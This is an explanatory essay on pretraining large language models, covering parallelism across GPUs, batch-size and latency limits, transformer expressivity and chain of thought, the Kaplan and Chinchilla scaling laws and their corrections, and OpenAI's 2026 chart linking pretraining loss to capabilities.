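Meta trained Llama on 16,384 GPUs by combining 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). For texts of 131,072 tokens, it also split each text's tokens among GPUs, which it calls context parallelism. Meta didn't use a mixture-of-experts model because it considered an ordinary transformer more stable to train.

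DeepSeek, by contrast, avoided tensor parallelism altogether because of its hardware. It had H800s, a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). DeepSeek used 16 pipeline stages, spread the experts 64 ways over eight servers, sharded the optimizer's state, and scheduled the work so that the GPUs kept calculating while tokens were on their way to experts.

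Such details have become scarce for the largest models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph complained in 2024 that the leading laboratories had become secretive. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) documents a run on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The model, Mula-220B-A10B, has 220 billion parameters. Going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles, the units into which Aurora's chips divide, kept about 90% of the ideal speed-up, so 32 times the hardware did about 29 times the work. If "A10B" means 10 billion parameters in use per token, as such names usually do, training on each trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A run of a few trillion tokens would take less than a hundredth of Llama's compute.

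### Why extra GPUs help less and less

When Meta doubled its GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, each GPU processed half as much text per step, and its efficiency fell from 43% to 41% of peak. Larger increases reduce efficiency more. In the simulations of a 70-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), using eight times as many GPUs made each step 3.75 times faster, which more than doubled the total GPU time per step.

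Hardware failures also waste GPU time. Because all the GPUs work in step, one failure can force the whole job to restart. During 54 days of training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a single GPU would fail only about once in ten years, but the run used 16,000 of them. Meta saved the state of the run regularly and automated most of the recovery. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and the run spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

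A less obvious limit comes from the batch. Data parallelism needs a large batch to divide, but the gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the text that the source could produce. Larger batches make the estimate less noisy until further precision hardly improves the step. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a measure of the noise, which *LIBRA* (2026) gives in its simplest form:

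B_noise = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples. In this theory, a step with a batch of size b makes 1/(1 + B_noise/b) of the progress that a noise-free step would make. If B_noise is 4 million tokens, batches of 4, 16 and 64 million tokens make 50%, 80% and 94% of that progress. Going from 16 to 64 million lets four times as many GPUs share a step, but takes 3.4 times as many tokens to make the same progress. The critical batch size is roughly the size above which larger batches take many more tokens and add little progress per step.

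The critical batch size grows during training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph connect this with the divergence between source and model. In their account, the closer the two are, the more samples it takes to tell them apart, and so to see which way the parameters should move. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens and raised them to 8 and then 16 million, and the Chinese model MiniMax-01 went from 16 to 128 million, according to *LIBRA*. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, doubts the assumptions behind the noise measure but confirms that the critical batch size grows. The institute trained its OLMo 1B model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps by increasing the batch size during training. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount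 of data rather than model size, though the largest model tested had only 1.2 billion parameters.

Training steps must follow one another, since each starts from the parameters that the last one left. A step also has a minimum duration. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a matrix multiplication with its communication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small the GPU's share of it. Epoch AI works out what follows for a network of 120 layers, with two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two in sequence on the way back:

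4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds per step

At most 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter (a ratio from a well-known scaling law), the largest possible model would have nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, half a million times as much as Llama 3 405B took. Adding more GPUs would not raise this limit.

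Efficiency would suffer much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because developers would have to cut the matrices into pieces too small to keep the GPUs busy. But these estimates depend heavily on the batch size. When Epoch AI assumed that the critical batch size grows faster, as Zhang and colleagues had found, the drop in efficiency moved to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Doubling the batch also quadruples the latency limit, since it allows twice as many tokens and therefore twice as many parameters. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic scenario, a run at the limit would use more energy than the world does in a year. They estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money may well be the tighter limit.

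### The price of working in parallel

A transformer can process all positions together because no position depends on another's final-layer output. The number of sequential steps therefore equals the number of layers. Llama 3 405B, for example, uses the same 126 layers to complete "2 + 2 =" as it does for the last line of a long calculation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. They assumed that the number of bits in each value inside a transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute whatever such a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least or at most k of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than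 some power of the input length. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If so, one pass of a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly, decide for every grammar and string whether the grammar generates the string, or determine whether any set of if-then rules is consistent. Short programs can solve all of these problems, so a compact rule can account for the data even if the network cannot apply it to every case in a single pass. This limit does not rule out addition, because a shallow circuit can compute all the carries at once.

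The result concerns exact answers on inputs that grow without limit, so it does not show that any particular network will fail on problems of ordinary size. A network with enough layers might solve every case short enough to occur in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest, without evidence, that the restriction might help learning by narrowing what a network can represent.

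Their proof also assumes that the network does not read its own output, and a chain of thought breaks that assumption. Each token the model writes becomes input to another pass, so writing a thousand tokens runs its layers a thousand times in series. Repeated squaring, for example, means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating with that remainder. Starting from 3 with a divisor of 187, the results are 9, 81, 16, 69 and so on. For a large divisor with unknown factors, nobody knows a much quicker method than doing the squarings one by one. A fixed number of layers cannot keep up as the number of squarings grows, but a model that writes down each remainder does only one squaring at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on this task and two others that are hard to do in parallel.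 Writing out the steps made them much more accurate, especially when they had few layers.

The number of steps a transformer writes out before answering affects which problems it can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if this number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, transformers probably still can't solve problems such as finding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers become strictly more powerful. In general, a transformer that writes r tokens can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in r steps. Conversely, as *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) recounts, it can do no more than such a machine does in roughly r² + n² steps, where n is the input length.

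Many short chains of thought cannot always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studies the problem of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. Under a standard conjecture, a majority vote over any practical number of very short chains is barely more accurate than random guessing on large graphs, while a single chain can solve the problem if it is long enough. Looped transformers also add steps in series, by running the same layers several times before they produce a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that they can match written steps on deterministic computations.

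These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The compression argument has the same gap. Pretraining can teach written steps only where the text contains them. It can teach those steps in parallel, because the causal mask works the same way on a worked calculation as on any other text. Where a page gives only the problem and the answer, the network has to produce the answer within its fixed number of layers. If the problem needs more steps than those layers allow, the network can at best learn a heuristic or memorise the result.

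## How does prediction error fall as models grow?

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives the compute for a training run but not the loss the finished model will reach. Developers want to know that loss in advance because they can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. They therefore train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to predict the losses of larger models. Such a formula is called a scaling law, and claim (c), that improvement with scale is predictable, rests largely on these laws.

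### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked mainly at OpenAI and trained transformers on an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only the size of the model limited its performance, the loss followed

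L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by the same factor whatever the starting size, so the results lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%. A similar formula with an exponent of 0.095 described models short of data, and another with an exponent of 0.050 described the best loss for a given amount of compute. According to these formulas, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters with plenty of data, or a million times as much compute.

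The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A design with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss also fell as models grew, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

These formulas predict that loss keeps falling toward zero as models grow, which cannot hold forever because text is not completely predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws for data and compute would eventually contradict each other. They recommended spending most new compute on larger models, so the amount of data would grow slowly. Eventually the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Llama 3 405B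 has since used about forty times that much compute.

### The Chinchilla formula

The advice on dividing compute did not last either. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
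- E is the entropy of the text, the loss of an ideal predictor.
- A/N^α is the loss that remains because a network with N parameters cannot match the ideal predictor, however well developers train it.
- B/D^β is the loss that remains because training used only D tokens and a limited number of steps.
- A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

The last two terms add up to the divergence between source and model. Hoffmann and colleagues found all five constants by fitting the formula to their training runs.

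For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and looking for the lowest loss gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

The researchers also estimated the best division in two ways without the formula. First, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and plotted final loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size for each budget, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. Second, they used the training curves of all their models to find the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

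| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Hoffmann, valleys | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Hoffmann, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's exponents imply 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens, while scaling parameters and tokens equally means ten times as many of each.

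Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting every kind of text in a large test collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. But it did worse on MMLU's formal logic and college mathematics questions, and on another test's questions about mathematical induction. These are single comparisons between two models, so chance may explain them. Still, they show that a model can predict text better overall without doing better on every task that calls for rules.

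### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. Developers usually start with large steps and shrink them over the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. These estimates were too high, because a model partway through the schedule is still taking large steps and would have reached a lower loss if the schedule had ended there. At small budgets, this favoured smaller models trained for longer, so the best model size appeared to rise too steeply as budgets grew.

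The range of model sizes also mattered. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly, so a slope fitted to small models doesn't hold exactly for large ones.

The two groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner trends. One of their small models, with two layers and 128 numbers per token, has 0.4 million parameters without the embeddings and about 7 million with them. The embeddings add only 6% to the largest GPT-2 design. The large model is therefore 3,750 times the size of the small one by Kaplan's count, but 220 times by Hoffmann's, which includes the embeddings. This difference also makes the best model size appear to grow faster in Kaplan's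 fit.

To see which law worked better in practice, Hoffmann and colleagues compared Kaplan's law with their own at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The optimal model size was 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

### What the replication corrected

The fitted formula's constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. To find out why the formula disagreed, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

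The Chinchilla paper contained two mistakes. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The more serious mistake was that the fitting program averaged the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The resulting smaller values made the program stop before it reached the best constants, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed.

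The early stop also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence interval was suspiciously narrow. They had reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N, and an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit's interval was about fifty times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a similar width from a more exact reading of the published graphs, with a central estimate of 0.50. So parameters and data should still grow about equally, and the corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other methods did.

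### A hundred times the compute

Suppose that developers give Chinchilla ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, for 100 times the compute. The new model has 700 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens. In each sum below, the first number is the floor E, the second is the parameter term and the third is the data term:

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
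|---|---|---|
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla | 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 | 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81 | 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.89 |
| Part above the floor | 0.247 → 0.124 | 0.157 → 0.069 |

With the published constants, the part above the floor halves. With the corrected ones it shrinks by 56%, but there was less of it to remove, so the loss falls by only 0.09 instead of 0.12. The corrected floor is so much higher that the published formula's prediction for the large model, 1.814, lies just below it. If the corrected constants were exact, no model could reach that loss on this text. (The standard error of E is 0.03, so the order of two such close numbers is not certain.)

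The correction also weakens the case for spending on more data. Limited data accounts for two thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss under the published constants, but slightly less than half under the corrected ones.

By contrast, Kaplan's compute law, which has no floor, predicts that the same hundredfold increase would cut the loss by 21%, from 1.94 to 1.54, well below either estimate of E.

### Why the curves are hard to extend

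The constants can compensate for one another, so a high floor with a steep curve above it may fit a set of runs about as well as a lower floor with a flatter curve. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five outliers, out of 245 runs in total, the floor, E, rose from 1.82 to 1.89, and B rose from about 2,100 to 12,500. The new floor equaled the loss that the fit without the outliers predicted for a model ten times the size of Chinchilla. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses such problems as a case of the Rashomon effect, the statisticians' name for several different models fitting the same data about equally well.

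Small uncertainties in the fitted curve grow as developers extrapolate it to larger training runs. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with an optimal ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A developer who chose the wrong end of that range would waste a meaningful part of the compute.

The formula itself may also be wrong. It adds separate penalties for too few parameters and too little data, but the value of extra data could depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which model size and data interact. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times larger far outside the fitted range than within it. The alternative was almost twice as accurate within the range but hardly better far outside it. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that the valleys at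 fixed compute were symmetrical when they fitted a parabola to each one, but the valleys are lopsided unless α equals β.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, warn that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change the resulting scaling law. Other researchers often cannot check these choices. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied the analysis code.

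Even so, the evidence for claim (c) is fairly strong where loss is concerned. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the valleys on runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the split they recommended between model size and data still held for Chinchilla, which used almost 200 times as much compute. They also found that model size and data should grow at nearly equal rates on another web corpus and on computer code. But Chinchilla tested only the split, and nobody can read the floor from a graph while every model is still above it. The models in all these runs saw most of their text only once, so the formula does not cover training on repeated data.

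### Competing explanations of the power law

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why the loss follows the fitted curve, but the reason "remains unclear", according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

The oldest of these explanations uses geometry. Suppose the data vary in d independent directions, and a network with N parameters can divide this space into N cells and learn one answer for each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving the width takes twice as many cells in one dimension but 1,024 times as many in ten. If the loss is proportional to a fixed power of the width, it follows a power law in N, with a small exponent when the data have many dimensions. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work from 2020 that linked the error in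 regression to the dimension of the data. Such a network doesn't need to learn a rule, because it only has to give similar answers to similar inputs.

Prediction error may also fall because larger models have more room to store features. A language model has to represent many more features than there are numbers in each token's list, so the features must share directions in its internal activity, which researchers call superposition. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the features then interfere with one another, and that this adds a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the length of the list. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in m dimensions, which measures their overlap, does average 1/m.

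The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to the number of layers times m². If depth and width grow together, N is proportional to m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). The fitted exponents α are 0.34 and 0.35, close to 1/3. However, interference would affect a stored phrase as much as a component of a rule, so we cannot tell from the exponent which of them the network holds.

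### A prediction from measurements of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for data from two properties of the text itself. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They measured a decline proportional to n^(−c). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a network can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than that. The greatest useful distance is therefore

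n* ∝ P^(1/(2c))

The second property is how much each additional token of context helps. As the context grows, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor in proportion to n^(−γ). Putting n* into this expression gives

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2c))

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, c was 0.88 and γ was 0.34, so the predicted exponent is 0.34/(2 × 0.88), or 0.19. With a hundred times as much text, a network would be able to use context about 14 times as far back, and its avoidable loss would fall by 59%. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, c was 0.94 and γ was 0.27, so the predicted exponent is 0.14.

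To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. On both collections, the slope of the measured loss was consistent with the prediction, especially for models that could take in longer texts. The researchers also plotted a separate curve for each context length, and when they rescaled the curves using c and γ, these fell almost onto a single line. This is a stricter test than matching one slope, and they did not adjust any constant to fit the loss.

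The two measurements still depended partly on the models. Nobody can count every possible long context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. The correlations in WikiText did not follow a single power law, and the team used only the short-distance part. Their experiments reached useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in over 100,000 at a time. The theory also covers only the amount of data, not the number of parameters.

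It does suggest that the networks learned more than a list of contexts. The derivation assumes that once a correlation between tokens a certain distance apart becomes detectable, the network quickly learns to use all the context within that distance. A model that counted each sequence of n tokens separately could not do this, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with n. On TinyStories, the errors within the usable distance fell faster than the overall loss, as the assumption requires. The networks must have generalised across contexts, but they could have used many partial regularities instead of the rules that produced the text.

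### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

The loss can also fall smoothly if a network learns each thing abruptly. Michaud and colleagues (2023), as Cagnetta and colleagues report, proposed that knowledge comes in separate units whose frequencies follow a power law. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that a network learns the commonest skills first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining loss is proportional to

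Σ k^(−(1+a)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−a)/a

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this is a power law with exponent a. With a = 0.34, a network that has 1,000 skills reduces its remaining loss by only 0.03% by learning one more, and that skill could be a complete rule, such as how to carry in addition. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point when they compared the loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total and doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it.

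The replication makes the simplest version of this account harder to accept. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the data exponent should be a/(1+a). With the published constants, the predicted exponent was 0.25, close to the fitted value of 0.28. With the corrected constants, the prediction is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37, about five standard errors away. The account might still hold if rare skills need fewer examples than common ones, or if the data term mostly reflects something else.

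The calculation works as well for memorised phrases as for skills if the phrases' frequencies follow the same pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Marcus Hutter that derives scaling exponents for a learner that only fills in a table. They also cite experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power laws in models trained on random walks through graphs, even where the data contained no power law. To predict a random walk as well as possible, a model needs only to represent which points are linked and how often the walk takes each link.

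## Does better prediction bring new abilities?

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss but not the abilities that come with it. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that connect the two for its own models. It had tested its base models since GPT-3.5 on the same text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out of training. Pachocki then listed the abilities that had appeared as the loss fell:

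| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Several later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Strong mathematics and cybersecurity skills |
| One of these later models | about 0.76 | 47% | First solutions to open mathematical problems |

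The typical probability is e^(−loss). It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next, which is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities. A typical probability of 47% does not mean that the model guesses right 47% of the time. A model that gave 99% to nine of every ten tokens and 0.05% to the tenth would score about the same (46%). Code has many nearly certain tokens, such as closing brackets, and some that are very hard to predict, and readers cannot tell from the average which of them a new model predicts better.

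Small improvements on each token compound over a long text. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token raises the probability a model gives the correct token from 40% to 47%, as a geometric mean. Over 1,000 tokens, this makes the whole text e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, times as probable and shortens the compressed file by a sixth.

Pachocki calls the abilities "emergent latent capabilities from progress on this one metric". He expects more of them at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would reach about 50%, but says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Pachocki's forecast is hard to test because it specifies a loss but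 no ability, so almost any impressive result at that loss would seem to confirm it.

### Three years at nearly the same loss

Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures on behalf of METR, a Berkeley organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one at the later rate.

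Models' abilities kept improving in the years when the loss was flat. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Task length grew eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the loss fell by 0.08, and about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the loss hardly changed. These measurements are noisy, especially for the longest tasks, but even if the estimate for GPT-5.2 were twice too high, the increase since GPT-4 would still be about 45-fold.

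Other measures also rose. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, went from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. The index has no natural unit. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the value of a point depends on modelling assumptions, and compares loss to reaction time, which does have a natural unit. But the direction of change is clear, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* promised "significant improvements in general intelligence" from a model whose base predicted code about as well as GPT-4's.

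Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. So large gains in ability did not require a lower loss. Pachocki would reply that the gains were already latent in the base model. He writes that GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further and build reasoning models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is plausible, but an ability that appears only after years of further training is hard to credit to a particular loss, since a different base model might have supported it too.

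The flat stretch also does not show that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. OpenAI was short of GPUs, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the steep fall in 2026 follows an ordinary scaling law or reflects better methods. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to using AI in its own research.

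There is also some evidence that abilities can lag behind improvements in prediction. OpenAI has measured how long a task its models can complete in the company's real research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate this length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than two influential forecasts implied. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times too long. The loss was falling at its fastest during those months. However, growth slower than forecast may still be considerable.

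Even where loss fell as ability rose, the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI's base models, post-training, tools and computing power all improved, so almost any two of these would be correlated. Mowshowitz argues on Don't Worry About the Vase that a lower loss need not have caused the jump in mathematical ability. A proper test would be to give two base models with different losses the same post-training and compare the results, but Pachocki doesn't describe such an experiment.

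### What could distort the curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, because OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. A small set makes each loss less certain. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss, and much of the error cancels when we compare models. A chance selection of files is therefore unlikely to produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

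A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a better candidate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same code into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose that o200k needs 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure). A model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and one that compressed it 5% better would seem not to have improved at all. This could make the improvement after GPT-4 look smaller than it was. It could not explain the drop in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer that cuts code into more tokens.

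The later models may also have trained on material similar to the test. Developers usually filter test material out of the training data by looking for shared runs of words, which misses passages with the same content in a different form. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained such near-copies for 78% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces, and exact copies of half the puzzles in a logic test called ZebraLogic. A company's code tends to repeat itself, so newer OpenAI code in the training data could make the held-out snapshot easier to predict, but outsiders cannot see that data to check.

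More code in the training mix would have a similar effect even without near-copies, because the model would get better at code and perhaps at little else. OpenAI concedes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A broader test would help, such as the benchmark of 546 domains that Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built in *Paloma*. They pointed out that developers commonly report one perplexity for a held-out set that contains several kinds of language.

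Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use. That is a typical probability of 44%, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so these numbers are directly comparable. For developers with other tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. PYMNTS reports his view that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable as they stand, along with a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Microsoft's loss is well below GPT-4's 0.91 on the same code, which makes it less likely that leaked company code accounts for OpenAI's whole improvement. However, Microsoft and OpenAI are close partners, and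 their training data may overlap.

A model can also have a very high loss and still be very capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider how a developer might evade the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes. They imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, yet it could do almost everything that other models do. The connection between loss and ability can therefore hold only among models that developers train in broadly similar ways and without trying to manipulate the score.

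Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then have removed 48% of the avoidable loss, but if the floor were 0.30, it would have removed only 25%. Pachocki may be right, but as long as the floor is unknown, his account fits a large leap after either a small improvement or a large one.

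### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers had argued for years about how loss relates to ability before OpenAI published its chart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher.

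Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps were created by the way the tasks were scored. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer completely right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead, its improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring methods, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for picking the right multiple-choice option.

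Their argument makes sudden changes in ability much less mysterious, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will find the smaller model useless and the larger one useful. Steady improvement in predicting each token can therefore suddenly change what people can do with a model.

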